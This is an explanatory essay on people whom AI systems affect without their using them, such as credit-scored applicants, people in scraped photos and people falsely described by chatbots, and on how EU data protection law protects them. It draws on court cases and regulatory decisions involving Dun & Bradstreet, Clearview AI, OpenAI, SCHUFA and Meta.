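# Whose interests an AI serves when the people it affects never use it

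## People affected by AI systems they never use

Companies and public bodies use software to score, film, describe and act on people who never asked for it and often do not know about it. A phone company may judge an applicant by another firm's formula, and a chatbot may answer questions about someone who has never used it. European law has dealt with such people for years, mainly through its rules on personal data. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have not settled whether a system should serve only those who run and use it or also the other people it affects.

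One of these people was a customer in Austria whom the court papers call CK. A mobile phone company refused to give her a contract, or extend one, for €10 a month, saying she lacked the financial standing to pay. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes these facts in its judgment in her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

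CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company had already told her her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it argued in court that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this was too little for her to understand how the score had come about. The company still told her nothing more, and the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the decision declined to do so because it thought the company had done enough.

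CK then went to court herself to have the decision enforced, and this second court noticed that, on the information Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to her, her credit standing was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his advisory opinion to the Court of Justice, Richard de la Tour (2024) described a "manifest contradiction" between that information and the phone company's conclusion. In February 2025, more than five years after the first court had found in her favour, the Court of Justice held that people in her position have a right to an explanation.

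### Four parties and their interests

A system of this kind involves up to four parties. The developer builds it. The operator is the business or public body that deploys it for its own purposes. The user interacts with it and gives it instructions. The affected third party is someone who neither runs nor uses the system but whose interests it affects.

One company can fill several of these roles. Dun & Bradstreet ran the scoring and defended its algorithm as a trade secret, so it was the operator and probably the developer too. The phone company is harder to classify because it obtained a score much as a user would, then relied on it for its own business as an operator would. CK, the affected third party, was the only one of the three who had not chosen to involve the software.

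Dun & Bradstreet, the phone company and the customer all wanted accurate scores, up to a point. Dun & Bradstreet sells assessments, and companies would stop buying them if they were usually wrong. The phone company gains nothing by turning away people who pay their bills. But a wrong score does not harm them all equally. When the phone company refuses someone who would have paid, it loses €10 a month and probably never finds out. The customer loses the contract, and other firms that rely on the same score may refuse her as well. A company has a reason to leave doubtful refusals unchecked if checking them costs more than the lost contracts are worth.

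The conflict over the algorithm was sharper. Dun & Bradstreet wanted to keep it secret, but CK could not contest her score without learning something about how it worked. She also could not take her business elsewhere, because she had never been Dun & Bradstreet's customer.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, expects the most serious failures when the people affected by a system are not the ones who create, deploy or profit from it. His main example is software that directs police patrols. It learns from past arrest records, which are a better measure of where police have been than of where crime occurs. Heavily patrolled districts produce many arrests, so the software sends still more patrols there. The residents feel the effects most and have the least access to ways to correct it.

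### Three degrees of distance

AI systems affect some people more directly than others, and how directly makes a big difference to what people can find out and which laws they can use.

The people closest to being users are those who asked for a service or a job but not for the processing that came with it, such as CK or a job applicant whose CV goes through sorting software. They know they applied, so a refusal gives them a reason to ask questions and somebody to ask, even if, as in CK's case, a different company has the answers.

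An AI system may also handle data about bystanders, the affected people who have no dealings with its operator. A firm that gathers photographs from the web to build a facial recognition database will pick up the faces of people who only meant to share holiday pictures with friends. The EU has banned untargeted scraping of this kind since February 2025, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the law of that name. Chatbots can affect bystanders less visibly. If someone asks a chatbot about a local dentist and the answer includes a malpractice suit that never took place, the dentist may lose a patient without ever learning why, because she isn't part of the conversation.

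"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic fake nude, also harm people who never use them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) outlawed these apps, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban depends on whether the person in the picture consents, regardless of the user's wishes, and that person may never have heard of the app.

The people most distant from an AI system are bystanders whose data it never handles. Suppose an airline cancels an evening flight, and one passenger tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to get him home. The agent books the last seat on the next plane within seconds. Another passenger, about whom the agent has no information, reaches the service desk a minute later and spends the night at the airport.

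It isn't obvious that anyone has wronged a traveller when someone else's AI agent books the last seat on a flight before she can. Somebody was going to get that seat, and a faster person could have beaten her to it without AI. The case is harder if the agent books seats on three flights to be safe and releases two of them in the morning, or if most travellers have such an agent and she does not.

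People can move between these positions. If a credit agency keeps a file on someone who has never applied for credit or a contract, she is a bystander whose data it handles. When she applies for a phone contract, she becomes the subject of a decision. If the booking agent had searched other passengers' reservations for seats that might come free, it might have handled the stranded traveller's data too.

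### The law in outline

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the main European law for anyone whose data a system handles. It has applied since 2018. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. A person can be identified by name, or by location data or an online identifier that singles them out. The data subject does not have to be a customer. Processing covers almost anything done with data, from collection to destruction. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the controller and owes the duties under the regulation.

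The GDPR also uses the term "third party" for someone outside the relationship between the data subject and the controller, such as a company that receives a score from a credit agency. The term does not refer to the affected person.

A controller needs at least one of six legal grounds:

- the data subject's consent
- a contract with the data subject, or steps that he or she requested before entering into one
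- a legal obligation on the controller
- somebody's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or fundamental rights override them

Consent is the only legal basis that requires the data subject to agree to the processing itself. A private company that handles strangers' data has no contract with them, and it seldom has a legal obligation, an official task or a need to protect someone's life. Without consent, it is mostly left with legitimate interests, so much of the law on bystanders is about how to weigh those interests.

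Every member state has an independent supervisory authority, a regulator that hears complaints, can demand information from the controller and can issue orders or fines. CK started with Austria's. When a dispute reaches a national court and depends on what EU law means, that court can put questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, through a preliminary reference. The Court of Justice only interprets the law, as a note to its press release on CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains. The national court then decides the dispute in line with that interpretation, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The 2025 judgment therefore settled what people like CK can demand anywhere in the EU, but the court in Vienna still had to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to give her.

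The GDPR applies when somebody processes personal data, whatever the software, and the judgment in CK's case does not depend on whether the scoring formula was AI. The AI Act, a separate EU regulation from 2024, applies to AI systems, which under *Article 3* are machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act sorts these systems by risk, and the European Commission lists nine banned practices. High-risk uses are allowed but carry the strictest duties. They include sorting CVs for recruitment and the credit scoring that decides who gets a loan. Some other systems have to meet transparency rules, and the rest are largely unregulated.

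Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider is roughly the developer, and the deployer is the business or public body that uses the system under its own authority. The deployer is the operator in the sense above, though the Act defines "operator" more widely, to include manufacturers, importers and distributors. A person who uses AI for private purposes is not a deployer.

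People affected by AI systems have a smaller place in the AI Act than in the GDPR, which gives data subjects a set of personal rights. The Act's list of about seventy definitions doesn't include "affected persons", although the phrase appears in the definition of AI literacy. Article 86 does give "any affected person" the right to have the deployer explain certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system.

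The Act does not depend on personal data, so it can help people about whom a system holds none, such as passers-by endangered by a faulty AI safety component in a transport network. It does little for the stranded traveller, because it is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a lost plane seat hardly counts as any of these.

Most of the Act's rules have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026. The rules for the listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. For now, someone in CK's position has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

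### Aligned with whom?

Aligning an AI system usually means making sure it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix objects that this does not specify whose intentions or values. He starts from a relationship that economists have long studied, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as an employer does to an employee or shareholders do to managers. Things can go wrong because the agent pursues something other than what the principal wants, or because the principal cannot see enough of what the agent is doing. The second problem can occur even when the two want the same thing.

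Both problems carry over when the agent is an AI. The patrol software has the wrong objective because it predicts arrests, while its stated purpose is to reduce crime. When nobody can trace a neural network's results back to their causes, its principals lack information. LaCroix adds another problem, that a system may have several principals who want different things, so it can be well aligned with one and badly aligned with another. He concludes that it makes no sense to call a sufficiently complex system aligned without saying with whom and to what degree. He also expects the difficulty to grow as systems become more general and reach more people, though he presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem.

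Whether CK was a principal depends on how one defines the word. LaCroix allows people whom a system merely affects to count as principals. In a narrower sense, a principal is someone whose instructions the AI follows and on whose behalf it acts, usually its developer, operator or user, which excludes CK. The narrower sense usefully separates two questions: whether the system does what the people directing it want, and whether it should do anything for people who do not direct it. If CK is a principal by definition, then a system that ignores her is automatically misaligned, which partly answers the second question without argument. One could object that the narrower sense is also biased, because it makes it easy to call a system aligned and never consider the second question.

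The court documents do not show why the software rated CK as it did. But suppose the formula worked as Dun & Bradstreet intended, and it cut the phone company's losses but led it to refuse a few people who would have paid. The software would then be aligned with both companies in the narrower sense. The booking agent is a clearer case because it made no error and did exactly what its user asked. Making either system more obedient would not help CK or the woman at the airport. Protecting them would take principals who care about strangers and give instructions accordingly, limits built in by a developer, or an AI that itself gives some weight to their interests. Theories of alignment disagree about which of these it should be.

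## When the law protects people who are not customers

A claim under the GDPR depends on whether the person can be identified in the data. Someone who has never used ChatGPT can therefore complain about what it tells other people about her, just as CK could demand answers from Dun & Bradstreet.

A claim under the GDPR can fail because the data do not identify anyone, or because a private person collected them purely for household use. The claim is also of little use to someone who doesn't know that a company holds data about her, so the GDPR requires companies to inform people whose data they got from another source.

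### Identifiable to whom?

Patrick Breyer visited several websites of German federal institutions, which stored his IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. The address was dynamic, meaning it changed from one connection to the next, so the websites could not tell from it alone who had visited, but his internet provider could. Breyer sued the German state, and the Court of Justice (2016) had to decide whether the address was personal data when held by a website that did not know his name.

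The court held that the address is personal data if the website operator has legal means of getting the identifying information from the internet provider. According to Simmons & Simmons' *European Court of Justice*, a law firm's note on the ruling, no single party needs to hold all the information, but combining it must be legally and practically possible. That seemed possible in Germany, because after a cyberattack a website operator could go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider.

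Information about strangers can easily meet the test for personal data. A face or a number plate can be enough, even if the company holding it doesn't know the person's name. But the same information can be personal data for one company and not for another, which affects whom a stranger can complain about.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower EU court annulled that decision.

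The press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains why the Court of Justice sent the case back on appeal. The Court accepted that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If Deloitte had no realistic way of finding out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the Board's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it knew then who they were, so whether Deloitte could later identify them made no difference. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

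Under the ruling, a person whose data end up with an AI developer may have no claim against it if the developer receives only coded records and cannot reasonably trace them back to her. She would have to go to whoever collected the data, if she can find out who that was. But a company that collects data under people's names must still inform them, even if it removes the names before passing the data on.

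### A camera pointed at the street

The GDPR does not apply to what a private person does in the course of "a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone with an address book would owe legal duties to everybody in it. The directive that preceded the GDPR had the same exemption, and a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš, tried to rely on it.

After unknown attackers had broken the windows of his family home several times, Ryneš put up a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. One night in October 2007, somebody broke another window, and the recording led the police to two suspects. One of them complained to the Czech data protection authority that Ryneš had filmed him unlawfully, and the authority agreed.

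The Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover the camera. It read the exemption narrowly to protect private life and, as Mondaq's *All quiet on the home front* explains, decided that filming even part of a public space is not a purely personal activity. The suspect had rights over the footage even though he had no relationship with Ryneš other than allegedly breaking his window.

The ruling brought passers-by within the law's protection but left open whether their interests outweighed the homeowner's, so it did not by itself require him to remove the camera. The Court also notes in its press release, *Judgment in Case C-212/13 František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), that the law can take account of a homeowner's interest in protecting the property, health and life of his family.

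### Telling people whose data came from elsewhere

Article 14 of the GDPR is meant for people who don't see their data being collected, such as someone whose name or photograph a company copies from a website. The company must tell them who it is, what data it has, where it got the data, why it is using the data and on what legal ground, who else will receive it, and what rights they have. It normally has at most a month to do so.

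The company does not have to inform people if doing so is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort". The GDPR's preamble lists the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as relevant. A company that relies on this exception must still protect people's interests, for instance by publishing the information.

A credit agency that opens a file on someone can usually write to her, but a company that copies billions of web pages has names and faces mostly without addresses. To contact everyone, it would have to collect even more data about them. So the more strangers a company collects data about, the more easily it can argue that it need not contact any of them. The argument has some merit, since few people would want a letter from every firm that has copied a page with their name on it. But public notice is a poor substitute if it appears only on the website of a company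 those people have never heard of.

### Clearview AI

The American company Clearview AI uses software called crawlers to copy images of faces from the public internet into a database, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Its customers, who include police forces, can search the database for a face. The people in the photographs have no relationship with the company.

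The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four found that it had no legal ground for processing the faces and ordered it to stop. The Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities also found that it had failed to inform people properly, while the French authority faulted how it handled people's requests to see or delete their data.

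The fines and orders have been hard to enforce. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was complying. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct, and that it was investigating whether it could hold the directors personally liable. Clearview did not formally object to the Dutch decision, but said publicly that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so a European regulator can collect little from a company with no European assets.

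Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal overturned both in October 2023. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), the tribunal ruled that the law did not cover Clearview's work because the company served only foreign law enforcement and national security agencies and their contractors.

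The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025 and held that the Commissioner had jurisdiction. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* explains that the First-tier Tribunal then had to consider Clearview's other objections to the fine. But in December 2025 Clearview got permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Three and a half years after the fine, no tribunal had ruled on whether collecting the faces was lawful.

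Clearview has no European customers, which has helped it avoid paying fines, but the GDPR still applies to it. The regulation covers foreign companies that either offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Clearview offers nothing to the people in its database, so the cases against it rest on monitoring and could not have been brought under a law that protected only customers.

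### OpenAI and people who had never used ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In April the authority offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, several of which explicitly covered people who did not use the service. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data. It had to give people a way to object to this use of their data and to have false information corrected, or deleted where correction was technically impossible. It also had to agree with the authority on a campaign in newspapers and on radio, television and the internet to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data.

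OpenAI published a notice and a form for objections and deletion requests, but said it was still researching how to correct information. For the campaign, it placed an interview with an executive in one newspaper and notices in two, put up a web page and prepared a video. The authority objected that OpenAI had not sought its approval for any of this first and that the plans were unlikely to reach the public.

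Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign. The authority found that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT before settling on a legal ground for training its models, had no system for checking users' ages, and had failed to report a data leak to the authority. At the end of March 2023, OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English and covered only the data people supplied by using the service. It did not inform users or anyone else about the personal data in the training material.

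OpenAI replied that since 2019 it had published research papers, technical documents and posts about training on public internet data. The Garante Privacy saw no reason why ordinary people, especially those who didn't use ChatGPT, would have read them. It added that non-users had practically no expectation that anyone would use their data this way. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, but the authority thought the training data might include information about the whole Italian population, or at least everyone with some public information online.

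The inadequate campaign accounted for €5.68 million of the fine, more than a third of the total. The authority stressed that non-users had received no other form of information. This seems to me the most practical part of the decision, because a company that cannot write to every stranger in its training data can still pay for radio and television time.

The authority based its finding on Article 13, which covers data collected from the person concerned, although non-users' data had come from elsewhere. OpenAI invoked the exceptions in Article 14 on appeal, which could have led to a ruling on how much effort a company must make for millions of people who don't use its product.

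The court in Rome did not get that far. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Italian authority no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mainly with the regulator of the member state where it has its main European establishment on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, nine months before the Italian authority finished its case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main European establishment.

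The Italian authority argued that it only had to hand over violations that were still going on, and these had ended. The judge rejected this argument because it would require a regulator to determine what kind of violation had occurred before anyone knew whether that regulator was entitled to decide the case. The authority has temporarily removed its decision from its website.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this had been the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch. The same article credits the 2023 ban with getting OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training within weeks. Blocking the product for four weeks did more for non-users than three years of proceedings over a fine.

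### False statements about named people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But he does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where the story was set, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to the real one.

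In March 2025 noyb (2025), a data protection organisation in Vienna, complained to the Norwegian authority on Holmen's behalf. It relied on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model, restrict its processing of his data in the meantime, and pay a fine.

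Holmen was a user when he typed in the question, but his claim would be the same if a neighbour had typed it, although he might never have found out. He told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented story counts as data about a real person depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. Holmen's case looks strong on that test, because ChatGPT presented the murders as news and attached them to his full name and real details of his life.

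OpenAI's main defence in the Italian case was that a language model produces likely text and cannot be fully accurate, and that the company warns users about this. A task force of European regulators, whose report the Italian authority drew on, accepted that ChatGPT's purpose is not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it thought users would probably take the answers as fact, and that warnings did not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle. Relying on warnings is also a problem because they go to the user, who can decide how far to trust an answer, and the person the answer describes has to live with that decision.

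It is also unclear what OpenAI can do to correct such errors. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking stops the false statement, but it may also suppress true information about the same person. By the time of Holmen's complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story about him, but noyb still wanted the model itself changed.

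noyb tried to keep the case in Norway. It directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office, where it could find only 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer support, had no real say over the model. That did not work: by October 2026, Jansen and Meyerdierks report, Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint. The Italian authority had already sent its own file on ChatGPT's accuracy to Ireland, because it regarded that problem as ongoing.

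### A café through smart glasses

Suppose a man in a café wears glasses with a built-in camera and films a friend across the table. The camera also captures a couple behind her, and the microphone picks up some of their conversation. The couple are not customers of the company that makes the glasses and may not realise he is filming.

Their faces and voices probably make them identifiable, even though the man doesn't know their names. Whether he owes them anything depends on the household exemption. Ryneš lost because his camera covered a public footpath, and *Bringing data protection home* (Woods, 2014) suggests that the judgment could reach beyond fixed cameras to other recording devices that private individuals use in public. A strict reading would cover anyone who films a birthday in a restaurant. A short clip for a family album still seems closer to household life than a camera that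 records a street day and night. The exemption becomes much harder to defend if the man records all day, publishes the footage or uses the glasses to identify the couple.

If the exemption doesn't apply, he has to inform the people he films. European regulators treat filming people as collecting data directly from them, so he falls under Article 13, which has no exception for disproportionate effort. He would have to explain the recording to every table in view. Few people will do that, and a small recording light on the glasses gives the couple only a fraction of the required information.

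Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so the wearer's exemption does not protect the manufacturer if the glasses send video to its servers and it uses the footage to train a model. If the glasses blur every face and disguise every voice before sending anything, the manufacturer might hold no personal data about the couple, following the reasoning in the Banco Popular case. The design of the glasses may matter more to people at the next table than any right they could exercise against the wearer.

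The couple at least appear in the footage, but the stranded airline passenger has no claim under the GDPR, because the term "data subject" excludes bystanders whose data a system never handles. The term can also exclude someone who lives in a heavily patrolled district but has never been arrested, if the police software uses only district totals.

This is awkward for AI agents, because an agent would have to find out something about the stranded passenger to take her needs into account, and its operator would then owe her duties under the GDPR. The operator would owe her no such duties if the agent took the seat without checking who else needed it. Ireland's regulator announced on 4 December 2026, in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about such systems.

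## How the law weighs a company's interests against a stranger's

A company that handles strangers' data without their consent usually relies on legitimate interests, the legal ground in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. Companies use it for purposes as different as preventing fraud and training AI models. Public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks.

### The three steps

The Court of Justice treats this as a test in three steps, and a company has to pass all of them.

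The company's interest must first be lawful, clearly stated and real. These conditions are easy to meet. The European Data Protection Board, through which the national supervisory authorities agree common positions, accepts in its Opinion 28/2024 that building a chatbot or detecting fraud can be a legitimate interest (EDPB, 2024). Making money can be one too. In October 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice held that a commercial interest of this kind doesn't need a basis in any statute, as long as it isn't against the law.

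The processing must also be necessary, which means that the company could not reasonably achieve its aim just as well in a less intrusive way. The tennis association had trouble meeting this requirement because it could have asked its members first. A company that copies web pages written by or about strangers can't easily ask them, so it may not have that option, but it may have others. According to the EDPB, if a developer could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary.

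The last step is to weigh the company's interest against those of the people concerned. The outcome depends on how revealing the data are, how many people they cover, whether any are children, what could happen to those people and what they could reasonably expect. According to the GDPR's preamble, a person's interests may override the company's if she had no reason to expect the processing when the company collected her data.

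For AI training, the EDPB would look at whether the data were public, whether the person knew they were online, whether she had any link to the company, and what privacy settings the website offered. It adds that a line in a privacy policy does not by itself make processing expected. Otherwise a company could improve its legal position by announcing its plans.

### The right to object

Article 21 lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests "on grounds relating to their particular situation", as the EDPB puts it. The company must then stop unless it needs the data for legal claims or demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. If someone objects to direct marketing, the company must always stop using their data for it.

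The company must be able to justify its processing even before anyone objects. At that stage, the processing is lawful unless the data subject's interests override the company's, so the company prevails if their interests are equally strong. Once she objects, the company needs compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, so she prevails if the two sides are equal.

An objection also makes the company look at one person instead of people in general. Suppose a website publishes the addresses of local business owners. Most of them may not mind, but one works from home and is hiding from a violent former husband. Her objection makes the company consider her situation, which it had no reason to do when it first weighed the interests.

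But she can object only if she knows about the website, and with AI it also matters when she objects. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. The developer can still leave her data out of the next model.

### Search results and old debts

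In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* announced an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security contributions. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still returned the announcement. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority, which took no action against the newspaper because the law had required it to print the notice, but told Google to remove the links.

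The Court of Justice decided *Google Spain* in 2014 under the directive that preceded the GDPR. It reasoned that a search for someone's name produces a structured overview of that person's life, which hardly anyone could have put together without a search engine. Google's economic interest alone could not justify so serious an interference with the person's rights. The Court held that those rights normally also override the public's interest in finding the information, though not if, for example, the person plays a role in public life.

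The ruling gave people a way to have particular search results removed, but Google could still index pages about them without asking. People normally apply to Google first, so Google weighs their interests against the public's before any regulator does.

Nine years later the Court of Justice set a firmer limit in *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency, and two people, identified as UF and AB, had been released from their remaining debts after insolvency. Germany's public insolvency register deletes records of such releases after six months, but the agencies' own code of conduct, as the Court's press release explains, allowed them to keep the records for three years. UF and AB wanted SCHUFA to delete theirs, and they went to court when the data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse refused to order it.

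The Court of Justice held that a private agency may not keep information about a discharge from debt longer than the public register does. A discharge is supposed to let people take part in economic life again, so it has existential importance for them, according to PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023). German law had already set how long the public needed the information, and the agencies could not extend that period through a code they had written themselves. For the first six months, when the information was public anyway, the Court left it to the German court to weigh the competing interests.

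UF and AB also won on a point of procedure that matters to anyone who complains. The Court held that national courts must be able to review a supervisory authority's binding decisions in full. The commissioner's view that SCHUFA had weighed the interests properly was therefore not the last word. (A separate ruling on the same day dealt with SCHUFA's credit scores as automated decisions.)

### Phone contracts and fraud

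Credit agencies also collect data about people who pay their bills. Until October 2023, a German mobile phone company told the credit agency SCHUFA whenever a customer started or ended a postpaid contract, and supplied the customer's name and other identifying details. Customers who chose the phone company had not chosen SCHUFA. A consumer association sued to stop the practice and lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) in October 2025.

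The BGH's judgment *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA* (2025) shows how much can depend on necessity. The phone company had to prove that it needed to pass the data to SCHUFA. It explained that fraudsters invent identities or sign many contracts in a short time, such as six in a week, to get expensive phones. A shared record of contracts helps expose them.

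The judges rejected every alternative they considered. They reasoned that fraudsters would refuse consent if the company asked for it, and that reporting only suspicious customers would leave out the early contracts that make a pattern visible. The association also suggested selling handsets separately from phone service, so that SCHUFA would hold records only on people who bought a handset on credit. But the judges held that they had to take the company's lawful business model as given. This makes the necessity test much easier to pass, since a company can design a product that needs a lot of data and then cite the product as the reason for collecting the data.

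The BGH gave fraud prevention great weight. It thought honest customers benefited too, because fraud can raise prices and a check with SCHUFA can catch someone using a stolen identity. The fact that someone has a phone contract is not sensitive and reveals little about how they live. Customers could probably expect the transfer, partly because the company's privacy notice mentioned it.

Germany's data protection authorities had concluded the opposite in 2021. They wanted companies to ask for consent, because otherwise agencies would gather huge amounts of data about the everyday business of people who had given no cause for it. The BGH replied that the authorities had considered credit assessment and not expressly fraud. It also found that they had wrongly required the company's interests to override the customers', whereas under the GDPR the customers' interests must override the company's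 to rule out the processing.

The BGH did not weigh what SCHUFA then did with the data, because the association had not challenged the details of that processing and had asked for a ban whatever they were. According to the privacy notice, credit agencies also used the data for scoring, which could affect customers far more than a fraud check. A month before the ruling, a court in Lübeck had asked the Court of Justice whether legitimate interests can justify such transfers if the agency also uses the data for scoring, but the BGH saw no need to wait for the answer.

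### Training AI on strangers' data

AI developers collect more data about more people than a credit agency does, and know less about who those people are. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applies to this practice, and the board answered in Opinion 28/2024.

The EDPB wants authorities to judge each model separately, and it neither approved nor banned relying on legitimate interests as the legal basis for training. It considers web scraping especially risky because it indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many people, and it mentions that people who feel watched may censor themselves. A developer can strengthen its case with safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. It might replace names with invented ones, skip websites that object to scraping, or wait between collecting the data and training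 on them so that people have time to act. It might also keep a list of people who don't want it to collect their data, or let anyone opt out without giving reasons, which is more generous than Article 21.

Several of these safeguards help only people who know about them. An opt-out list, for example, protects the few who find it, while replacing names and skipping websites protect everyone in the data, including people who have never heard of the developer.

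Meta planned to start training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024 but postponed after objections, including from the Irish regulator. After the opinion, Meta submitted a revised plan, and the regulator consulted its European counterparts and recommended further changes. Meta added an objection form and steps to remove identifying details. In April 2025 it announced that it would train on adult users' public posts from 27 May, and the regulator did not stop it.

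The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction and has published the judgment. The court ruled on 23 May 2025, eleven days after the application, so it made only a summary assessment. It accepted Meta's aim of offering an AI assistant adapted to regional customs, and found no reliable alternative to real posts. It refused the injunction after weighing the interests of three groups.

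Users who had posted about themselves since 26 June 2024 had to expect the training, because Meta had announced by then that it would start that day. Those with older posts did not have to expect it, since for a long time few people knew that AI needed training data. But they could object or make their posts private, and the court thought this protected them well enough.

The third group was people who appear in somebody else's posts. If a man posts a photograph of his neighbour, only the man can object or make it private, whether or not the neighbour uses Facebook. Schools, nurseries and companies could not object for their accounts. The court acknowledged that people in this position could not prevent the training, but it still ruled for Meta because it considered the interference with their rights rather slight, given Meta's other safeguards. The posts were already public and open to search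 engines, and the court thought a detail that appeared only once would probably be lost among the rest of the data.

The court therefore ruled against the group that had no choice as well as the groups that did. This is hard to reconcile with the weight it gave to the ability to object when it discussed users with old posts. If an easy way to object makes the training acceptable for those users, the lack of one should count heavily in the neighbour's favour. The court's answer is that the harm is small in any case, but that depends on how well the safeguards work, which the court could examine only briefly.

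The court also gave Meta's interest extra weight because the preamble of the AI Act states the aim of making the EU a world leader in AI. The same sentence says AI should be secure, trustworthy and ethical, so the court could equally have used it to support the people in the photographs. The court left out harm that the finished model might do later, such as spreading disinformation, because it could not yet foresee that harm and people could take separate action against it.

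The court had more difficulty with sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data, with an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves. If someone else posts about the neighbour's illness, she has not made it public herself. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court nevertheless held that the prohibition would need "activation" through a request from her to remove the data. It took this idea from a Court of Justice ruling on search engines. But someone who finds an unwelcome search result can see what to complain about, while the neighbour would have to guess that a post about her was in Meta's training data. The Cologne judges were not certain of their position and said that in full proceedings they would consider referring the question to the Court of Justice.

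The judgment in the urgent case is final, though heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still bring a full case. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta has been training on public posts since 27 May 2025.

The ruling offers limited support to companies that scrape the web. The court remarked that scraping would interfere much more with people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not apply. It also refused to let common industry practice determine what people should expect, which would have allowed a company to defend scraping by showing that others did it too.

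### The Digital Omnibus

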